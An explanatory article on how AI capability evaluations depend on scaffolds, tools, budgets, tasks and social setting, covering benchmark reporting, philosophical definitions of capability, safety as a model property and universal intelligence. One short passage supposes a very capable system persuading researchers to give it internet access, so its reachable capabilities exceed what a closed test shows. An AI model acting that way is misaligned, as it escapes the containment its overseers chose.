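# Context-Dependent and Context-Free Evaluation of AI Capabilities

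## What a capability evaluation measures and what it takes as given

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Evaluators give the system tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or answering graduate-level chemistry questions, and record how often it succeeds. The tasks may test almost any skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) mentions mathematical reasoning, causal inference, legal reasoning and deception. Propensity evaluations instead test how a system tends to behave. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can write a persuasive lie, even if the model almost never does so.

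Developers use the scores to track progress and to show that new models improve on old ones. Buyers use them to choose products. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, and regulators use them as evidence of risk. Carro and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions.

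All these readers care about something outside the test, such as their own office, next year's models or a criminal with internet access. The test takes place in one environment, meaning everything it holds fixed besides the model: the tools, the tasks, the budget, the people the model is compared with and the surrounding institutions. Evaluators disagree about whether to state each result for a named environment or look for measures that hold across environments.

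### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded by a fixed method, that evaluators give to many systems to compare them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likens benchmarking to a student taking an exam in class.

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, is among the simplest benchmarks. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how it is scored. The evaluator writes a template that wraps instructions around each question and chooses sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's answers. The evaluator then sends the questions to the model, usually over the internet to a company that hosts it. A program extracts the chosen letter from each reply and checks it against the key, and the score is the share of correct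 letters. Even for this simple test, four widely used versions differ in their wording, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance could explain that spread with so few questions.

Tests of agents involve more components. An agent is a model that works in steps, for example by running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. To do this it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and keep notes. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, the agent edits code in an isolated computing environment, and a suite of tests then runs the edited code. Switching the scaffold alone changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11%, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

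### Three layers of context

The things that a test takes as given form three layers: the technical set-up, the tasks and the society around the system.

The technical set-up includes the exact model, because a product name may cover several releases and many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. The set-up also includes the model's affordances, which are the resources or opportunities for acting on the world that the evaluator gives it, such as internet access or a program that runs code. Affordances can greatly affect scores. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a study that reran four benchmarks, removing tools cut the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on a materials science test from 74% to 38%.

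The scaffold determines how the model uses its affordances. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools from the other two, so some of the difference may be due to affordances.

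Budget belongs to this layer too. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the caps to between ten and a thousand times their usual level on benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier results from cybersecurity. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Hardware limits can also affect results. Anthropic ran one agent benchmark under six allocations of computing resources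 after finding that a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, training or extra computation. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI values it as a guard against underestimating a model. But elicitation can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model, if they adjust their prompts to fit the particular questions in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, therefore recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators tune on one part of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and compute the final score only on tasks held out from tuning.

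The task layer covers which tasks the evaluators include, how they grade them and whom they compare the model with. Mistakes in the tasks directly affect the score. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, had 28 of its 89 tasks repaired in May 2026. One model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, then scored 12.1% higher. The choice of tasks also affects scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. Developers can train for such tasks, which inflates scores, while an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA can make a capable agent fail.

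A human baseline is the measured performance of people with stated skills and tools on the same tasks. Without one, a reader can hardly tell whether a score of 10% is poor or remarkable. Evaluators need to describe these people as fully as they describe the model. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, evaluators state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications the participants had and what resources they could use.

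The social layer consists of the institutions, defences and alternatives that surround a system when someone uses it. It is the easiest layer to overlook because nobody has to set it up. CSET distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to someone with bad intentions. A test can show that a model correctly answers a question about a dangerous virus, but it does not measure how easily the user could have found the answer elsewhere.

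An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues included an institution in the test. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. Its success depended partly on Apple's review process at the time. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published, because agents might soon submit apps in bulk. If Apple made its review stricter, the same agent could fail.

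### The parts of a complete claim

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argued that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the threats they considered, the tasks that stand in for those threats and the quality of their elicitation. A sentence with eight slots gives most of those assumptions a place:

> As of date D, model M succeeds at rate p on tasks T, compared with people H, when elicited by method E with affordances A and budget B.

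E includes the scaffold, prompts and reasoning settings, A includes the tools the model can reach through the scaffold, and T includes grading. The social layer has no slot of its own. H includes part of it, since people's results depend on the tools and training available to them, and the date serves as a proxy for the rest. A date is rarely enough for a claim about harm or usefulness, so the evaluator should also name the defences and alternatives.

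Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score, fill only some of the slots. For example, the top row of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in mid-2026 listed the following:

| Slot | Top row of the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| M, model | GPT-5.5 |
| E, elicitation | Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold; no column for prompts or reasoning settings |
| A, affordances | no column |
| B, budget | no column |
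| p, success rate | 83.4%, plus or minus 2.2 |
| T, tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| H, people | no column |
| D, date | May 1, 2026 |

This is better than usual because the table names the scaffold and gives a margin of error. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which draws on an earlier version of the same data, ranks each model only by its result with its best scaffold.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every result for agent benchmarks lacked both the evaluation plan and its limits. The collection draws heavily on leaderboards and structured records, so some of these details may exist in the text of developers'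 reports, but a reader comparing scores would have to look for them.

Academic papers often leave even the date and the model vague. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader of such an abstract may mistake the failure of an old, cheap model without tools for a limit of AI in general.

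### How two models can change places

A hypothetical example shows what a blank slot can hide. Suppose a benchmark has 100 bookkeeping tasks, half requiring careful reading of contracts and half requiring long calculations. Two models, Alder and Birch, take the test without tools and then with a program that runs code.

| Invented results | Reading (of 50) | Calculation (of 50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
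| Alder, no tools | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Birch, no tools | 35 | 15 | 50% |
| Alder, with code | 40 | 25 | 65% |
| Birch, with code | 35 | 42 | 77% |

Alder scores 10 points higher than Birch without tools. Birch writes better programs, so it gains 27 points from a code tool while Alder gains 5, which puts Birch 12 points ahead. Which model is better at bookkeeping therefore depends on whether slot A is empty or contains a code tool.

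Changing the mix of tasks can reverse the order again. If 90 of the 100 tasks were reading and 10 were calculation, and both models kept their success rates with the tool on each type of task, Alder would score 77% and Birch about 71%. A law firm and an accounting firm could therefore be right to choose different models, even with the same tools.

Real reversals among leading models have so far been less clear-cut. On the harder GAIA tasks, Starace found that GPT-5.5 led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 76.4% to 69.4% in a simple loop that alternates reasoning with action, but Gemini led by 86.0% to 82.2% in a scaffold that writes a plan and then carries it out. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own scaffold led Claude 5 Fable in Anthropic's by 83.4% to 83.1%, but Claude led by 80.4% to 78.2% in the benchmark's shared scaffold.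 Those differences are also within the margins of error. Starace cites a larger study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable. The evidence that set-up changes scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes rankings.

### The two positions

Some evaluators treat the environment as part of the result. They report context-indexed measures, which state a result for a named environment. They would publish Birch's 50% and 77% as separate findings and would not say how good Birch is without naming the environment. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* applies this view to programming tools, treating a model's name alone as an incomplete unit of comparison. Similarly, a NIST draft of August 2026 sets out a method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's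 *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

On the other view, evaluators should look for context-free measures, which are meant to describe the model in any environment. The four scores in the example would then reflect a few underlying abilities, such as reading, arithmetic and programming, and the evaluator's job would be to infer those abilities and report them once for all environments. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which researchers label the mental demands of existing benchmark questions and use the scores to infer a profile of each model. An older disagreement among philosophers, about what it is to have an ability, underlies this one.

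Evaluations can be context-free to different degrees. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report capability as a curve over the amount of computation, so that the result no longer depends on a single compute budget, though it still depends on the tools and tasks. A capability profile is meant to be less dependent on context, because it should also apply to tasks outside the test. Its developers acknowledge that the profiles so far rest mainly on text-based benchmarks and describe base models without the tools of a working agent. They attribute these limits to the available benchmarks and expect richer ones to address them. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training, requires no tools or human comparison, but someone still has to choose the text.

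Different purposes can also call for different answers. The International Network lists comparability and external validity as separate aims in designing a test. Comparability calls for like-for-like conditions across models, and external validity calls for conditions close to those of actual use. Epoch AI likewise considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but would use leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. A forecaster needs a quantity that keeps its meaning from year to year, such as the length of task a model can complete, while a hospital choosing software needs results from conditions close to those on its own wards. Someone certifying that a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do in the environment an attacker will assemble, but can only estimate the attacker's tools and money.

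## Deciding whether a capability belongs to the model or to the model in its setting

A concert pianist waiting in an airport with no piano still has the general ability to play, but she lacks the specific ability, which also requires an opportunity to play. Whether she "can" play therefore depends on which ability is meant, and claims about what AI models can do are ambiguous in the same way. A model that reliably books flights through a web browser keeps the general ability to book them when a company installs it without a browser, but it cannot book any in that setting.

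People who want context-free measures are usually interested in general abilities, while those who want context-indexed measures are usually interested in specific ones. But philosophers often reserve "specific" for an ability on a single occasion. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of Jian, who can hit a home run in general but may be unable to hit one on the next pitch. An evaluation result for a named environment is less specific than that, because it covers a type of occasion, such as any customer's request to one airline's booking assistant.

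### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin adapt an analysis of human ability that goes back to the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore, on which a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. They do not want to assume that a language model has a will, so they need another account of trying.

Harding and Sharadin need the idea because two simpler definitions of a capability are too permissive. If one success were enough to show a capability, a program that picks words at random would be capable of almost anything, because it might produce any given answer by luck. A stricter definition requires reliable success across many questions under at least one set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling settings. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most AI researchers implicitly use this definition, but it counts some coincidences as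 capabilities. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Its performance fell when researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Another team found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

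Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

> Model M can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions B, M reliably succeeds at X across questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the part after "if". They propose a test for it that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of "+". A model following the instruction to answer 57 fails the first half of the test. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second half, even when it happens to pick 57. A model can also try and get the answer wrong, for example if it consistently gives 58.

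To measure a capability in this way, an evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts and scores the rest. Suppose a model receives 200 requests for fake product reviews, refuses 150, and writes convincing reviews for 45 of the other 50. It succeeds on 22.5% of requests but on 90% of attempts, and the 90% is the better guide to its capability. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it refuse many harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin explain this effect in the same way, saying that the training mostly reduces how often the model tries and leaves its success rate when it tries much the same. However, they warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts, and the 50 requests the model accepted might have been the easy ones.

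The test for trying is hard to apply to translation, because an evaluator can hardly find a change to the input that is irrelevant. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may sometimes have to study a model's internal workings instead.

A harder case for the definition is a model trained so well that no prompt can make it attempt hate speech. Most people would say it has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Following work on human abilities, Harding and Sharadin can amend the definition to cover only actions that are practically available to the model. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. That probability depends on the prompt and other background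 conditions, so the amendment ties the capability more closely to the setting.

### Whether the definition makes capability relative

Under the original definition, an evaluator searches for conditions under which the model succeeds, rather than testing it under one fixed set. To that extent, the capability belongs to the model. A model that fails with a poor prompt but succeeds with a good one had the capability all along, just as an antiques expert keeps the ability to recognise a forged Ming vase when the lights are off.

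Whether a capability belongs to the model or to the model in its setting depends on choices the evaluator makes, starting with what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that takes in text and scores every possible next token. They treat everything else as background, including the sampling settings, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), any content filters and the scaffold. They call this choice largely conventional. As a rule of thumb, they count whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test of a model as part of it, and they say an especially complex scaffold may create a new model.

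Tools raise a further problem. If the background can include a calculator, a model that sends every sum to it will succeed reliably. The model will also pass the test for trying, since its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording. The definition rules out prompts that give away the answer, but it does not settle whether this model can add. The evaluator still has to specify part of the environment by deciding which tools to allow.

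For evaluating a particular product, Harding and Sharadin recommend a narrower version of the definition. The evaluator holds fixed whatever the developer holds fixed and varies only what users can change, which for a chat website is mainly the prompt. If the website has a filter that blocks every harmful answer, the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers, but the filter masks it. Philosophers compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which people cannot break even though they are still able to break vases in general.

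A specific ability can also exist without the general one. An expert who has memorised every vase an auction house handles can reliably pick out the forgeries there, though he could not judge an unfamiliar vase. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions is reliable if its users ask only those questions. Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a general ability until the evaluator has ruled out memorisation.

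The definition also affects how evaluators should compare models. Harding and Sharadin argue that evaluators should test each model under the conditions that suit it best, because the same prompt may hold one model back more than another. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, instead gives every model the same prompts, and its developers regard prompts as part of how people use a model. Both methods are reasonable. Testing each model under its best conditions shows what it can do, while using identical prompts shows what a user who writes such prompts will get from it.

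### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

An auditor who must decide whether a company may connect a model to the internet has to keep track of opportunities as well as abilities. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, introduced a vocabulary for this purpose. It starts from the affordances that a system has at present and distinguishes three sets of capabilities:

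- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system could do right now, with its current affordances.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its current position.
- **Absolute capabilities** are what it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could ever obtain them.

A chatbot stored on a switched-off computer has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it cannot hold one now or do anything to start one. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a system that cannot add six-digit numbers by itself but can browse the web, so it could find and use an online calculator.

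A hypothetical email assistant at a small accounting firm shows how the categories relate. It reads the inbox and drafts replies, which an employee checks and sends. It can also fill in a form to ask the office manager for more tools.

| Category | The email assistant |
|---|---|
| Available affordances | The inbox, a drafting window and the request form |
| Contextual capability | Drafting a reply to a client |
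| Reachable capability | Sending the reply itself, because the manager usually approves requests for the sending tool |
| Absolute capability that is out of reach | Moving money between accounts, which it does reliably in tests with a banking interface but which nobody at the firm will allow |
| Propensity | Asking an employee when a client's message is unclear |
| Behaviour | Drafting 40 replies on Monday and requesting the sending tool once |
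| Effect on the world | A client relies on a wrong date in one reply and pays a tax bill late |

In terms of the pianist example, the assistant has a general ability to move money but no specific ability to do so at this firm. Whether it can get the sending tool depends on the people around it. If a stricter manager takes over and rejects every request, the assistant can no longer get the tool, even though the model has not changed.

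Sharkey and colleagues arrange these categories in a causal chain. Laws and company rules influence how developers design the training. The design, the training data and the amount of computation determine what the system learns and therefore its internal structure, which determines its absolute capabilities and propensities. Decisions about deployment and security determine its affordances, which combine with its capabilities and propensities to produce its behaviour and its effects on the world. An auditor can follow the chain backwards from a harm. For the late tax bill, the auditor would examine the draft, then the checking before it was sent, then how the system handles dates, and finally its training.

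The chain shows why the three sets can change separately. While developers train a model on a fixed collection of text, its absolute capabilities may grow enormously, even though all it can do during training is predict the next piece of text. Releasing the model to the public then gives it many new affordances without changing its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a company proposes to change a system's affordances.

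Limiting a system's affordances may not be enough. A very capable system that can only exchange messages with researchers might persuade them to give it internet access. Its general abilities would then make its reachable capabilities much larger than its contextual ones. An auditor who tested only the closed environment could miss this.

"Absolute" is a misleading name in one respect, because to use the category in practice an auditor has to limit the affordances to a plausible range, much as Harding and Sharadin's evaluator has to decide which tools count as background. A hypothetical set of affordances could include a calculator or, taken literally, a link to a much stronger model, which would make almost every system capable of almost everything.

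The two schemes also differ on what counts as part of the thing being assessed. Sharkey and colleagues assess AI systems, including the system prompt and any database the model consults. Suppose the accounting firm adds a tax manual to its assistant's system prompt, and the assistant starts answering tax questions correctly. For Sharkey and colleagues, the assistant's absolute capabilities have grown. For Harding and Sharadin, the firm has changed the background conditions, and the model may have been capable of answering from a manual all along. Because the claim that the assistant "gained a capability" is true under the first scheme but doubtful under the second, evaluators who make it should state whether they count the prompt as part of the assistant.

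### Whether safety is a property of the model

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model concerns safety. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output causes harm usually depends on facts the model does not have. Someone with bad intentions can withhold those facts. Developers therefore cannot make a model refuse all harmful requests without also making it refuse many innocent ones.

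Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page or file, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, including legitimate marketing.

They make a similar point about disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for false statements, a propagandist could use it to summarise real news accurately and then add a misleading frame. They cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

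Their pathogen example differs partly from the phishing case. They argue that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the organisms and spreading them. A would-be attacker's questions about those steps would mostly concern general biology, so a model could avoid helping only by refusing to assist with bioengineering. Like the phishing case, that part of the argument holds however capable models become. The claim that information is not the main obstacle describes 2024, and it could become less reassuring if better models gave more help with the laboratory work.

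Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions where the content itself is the harm, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

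In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that developers should sometimes intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on the model useless. O'Keefe addresses where to intervene, while they mostly address what harm depends on, and the two can differ. For example, a car's safety depends on its driver and the road, but fitting good brakes is still worthwhile.

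In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover (2026) treats safety as a property of the whole system, with the model as one component. He describes a system that uses a model to look at photographs and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model is. This is an extreme case of a filter masking a general ability, and the filter works only as long as nobody connects the same model to another system.

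Developers can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users' identities, for example through their affiliation with a research institution, before releasing answers in risky categories. An institutional affiliation is harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. With such checks, a virologist and an anonymous user could get different answers from the same model.

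### How far the argument carries over to capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety does not show that capability depends on the setting in the same way. In the phishing example, the model can write an equally persuasive email whether the sender is a shop or a criminal, which is why it cannot tell the two uses apart. The argument relies on the model's ability staying the same while the harm depends on how that ability is used.

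A claim about a capability carries over less well to new settings when it includes an outcome in the world. "Can write an email that readers find persuasive" describes something that belongs mostly to the model. "Can steal passwords from a bank's employees" also depends on the bank's spam filter, staff training and login system. Many of the capabilities that worry regulators are of this second type. An evaluator can make such a claim apply in more settings by replacing the outcome with a narrower skill, but the regulator then learns less about harm.

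The user matters as well. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what someone can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that cannot create it on its own, and testing the model without a user would not reveal this.

A capability can also fail to carry over to a new setting when the model's task looks the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A defender of context-free measures could say that the tool never had the general ability to predict sepsis, and that the validation measured something narrower. That may be right, but the validation would still have misled a hospital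 that relied on it when deciding to buy the tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made it clearer that their emphasis on context does not rest on doubts about AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan classify responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They rate many heads of AI companies high on the first measure and low on the second, and defenders of existing institutions the other way round. They rate themselves high on both, since they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

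They also consider alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, only one of a broad set of defences, and want society's resilience to become central. This fits their 2024 position on safety. On capability, they accept that models are improving in general, but think context matters mostly later, in what institutions do with the models. Someone could agree with all of this and still report capabilities with context-free measures.

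### Realists and pluralists about intelligence

A related dispute is about whether intelligence is one thing or many. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two views. Realists hold that one universal process underlies all intelligent behaviour, and that scientists can discover it and rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Some realists have written formulas that rank systems by their average success over all possible environments. Pluralists believe there are many kinds of intelligence, each inseparable from the environment in which it developed, and that ranking whole systems is therefore meaningless.

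Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that "planning a route" is a human description, and that an ant in a desert and a person in a city face different problems.

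The two views lead researchers to read the same results about AI in opposite ways:

| Evidence | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise smoothly as developers use larger models and more data | Models are approaching a general ability | Developers are getting better at the benchmarks they chose |
| A large model passes a test that smaller ones failed | A new ability has emerged | A pass mark makes gradual improvement look sudden |
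| A model plans badly | More training or better engineering can fix this | Statistical prediction differs in kind from human thought |

Newer evidence also fits both readings. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report rapid progress on research tasks whose answers are easy to check, but expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in an open-ended test. A pluralist can take this as a sign that success on one type of task is weak evidence of success on another, while a realist can expect the gap to close as models improve. The three researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would at least show whether the gap is closing. Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that more data alone can settle the wider dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the data are evidence of.

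If pluralists count every strategy that suits its environment as intelligent, then almost every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists should then ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to particular others. They also note that people can mix the views. For example, a researcher might believe in a universal process but test each skill separately because no good universal test exists yet.

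The same three researchers argued for abandoning the concept in *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025). They want evaluators to measure generality, meaning a model's average success over a range of tasks:

> E(M) = the average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how often each type of task comes up. An evaluator can calculate this average without assuming that one fixed set of tasks will always be representative, or that a hidden quantity called intelligence produces the scores.

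Dhar and colleagues argue against such a quantity by comparing ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, with LMArena, a ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. Models that do better on one do not necessarily do better on the other. This is weak evidence, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so a realist does not have to expect the better reasoner to be more popular.

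Dhar and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The third aims for good average performance across all three sports and succeeds. But Dhar and colleagues assume these outcomes rather than derive them. Their formula for realism allows the hidden quantity to be a list of numbers, and a list with one number for each sport would always fit the scores. The interesting question, which only data can answer, is whether a list much shorter than the number of tasks can predict the scores.

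Average success also depends on context, because someone has to choose Q. Alder and Birch, the invented bookkeeping models, swapped ranks when the share of calculation tasks fell from a half to a tenth, although neither model had changed. Dhar and colleagues try to reduce this dependence by plotting success against difficulty and measuring how tightly the successes cluster. But their formula treats a wider range of successes as scatter, so it rates a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder as about 32 times more general than one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, point out that researchers disagree about the meaning of generality as well as that of intelligence.

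The most natural argument for realism is that models that do well on one test often do well on others. Dhar and colleagues answer that this may be because the tests require some of the same skills. Suppose models differ in many small, unrelated skills, and each of two tests draws equally on six of them, with three in common. If every skill varies by the same amount, the scores will have a correlation of 0.5, even though no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument in 1916 against Charles Spearman's theory of general intelligence in humans.

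A realist can grant this and still defend using a common measure. Dhar and colleagues say that intelligence may exist but that invoking it doesn't help evaluators in practice. It would help if a few numbers inferred from old tests predicted scores on new tests better than the old scores did. Evaluators could use those numbers whether they reflected one ability or a stable overlap among many. If the overlap changed, for example because developers began training for particular tests, the predictions would get worse, and the realist would have to explain why.

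### What each side has to concede

Favouring context-free measures does not require a belief in general intelligence, since a model could have thousands of unrelated abilities and keep each of them across settings. But evaluators can only observe an ability in some setting. They have to choose the tasks, draw a line between the model and its tools, and stop searching for better prompts at some point. Claims that a model cannot do something are therefore always weaker than claims that it can, because one good demonstration establishes an ability, while a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right conditions. Sharkey and colleagues draw the same conclusion about tests of behaviour, and hope that a better understanding of models' internal structure will eventually support firmer claims about what models cannot do.

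Those who favour context-indexed measures have to concede that they also attribute something lasting to the model. When an evaluator replaces Alder with Birch and changes nothing else, only a difference between the models can explain a lasting change in the score. Any use of a result also extends it beyond the test, if only to next month's customers. The accounting firm can reasonably expect its email assistant to keep drafting good replies because it expects the model's abilities to stay the same while the emails change. A thief who copied the model would not be bound by the firm's settings. The firm's tests, which used an inbox and a request form, would be little evidence of what the thief could do with the same model and a banking interface.

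## Defining capability across all possible environments

An evaluator who cannot predict where people will use a model could try to score it across every possible environment. The AI theorists Legg and Hutter made the best-known proposal for doing this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Drawing on experts' informal definitions, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they intended the definition to apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. An IQ score would not serve this purpose because it ranks a person against other people, and a similar ranking of machines would shift with every advance in technology.

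### The formula for universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Rewards replace instructions, much as a researcher who cannot explain a maze to a rat guides it with food. One drawback, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that the agent has to work out what the task is as well as solve it, so a low score may reflect a failure at either. The agent's universal intelligence is:

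> Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, treated as a policy, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything the agent has seen so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. It contains the goal, because it determines which actions earn rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
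- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, written for a fixed computer known as the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

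Some environments have to count for more than others, because E is infinite and equal weights would add up to either infinity or zero. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. With these weights, agents that expect the simpler pattern score higher on average. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty, since a complex environment could give the full reward whatever the agent did.

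Specialized systems score badly on this measure. IBM's Deep Blue computer excelled at chess, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas engineers would have to rework Deep Blue.

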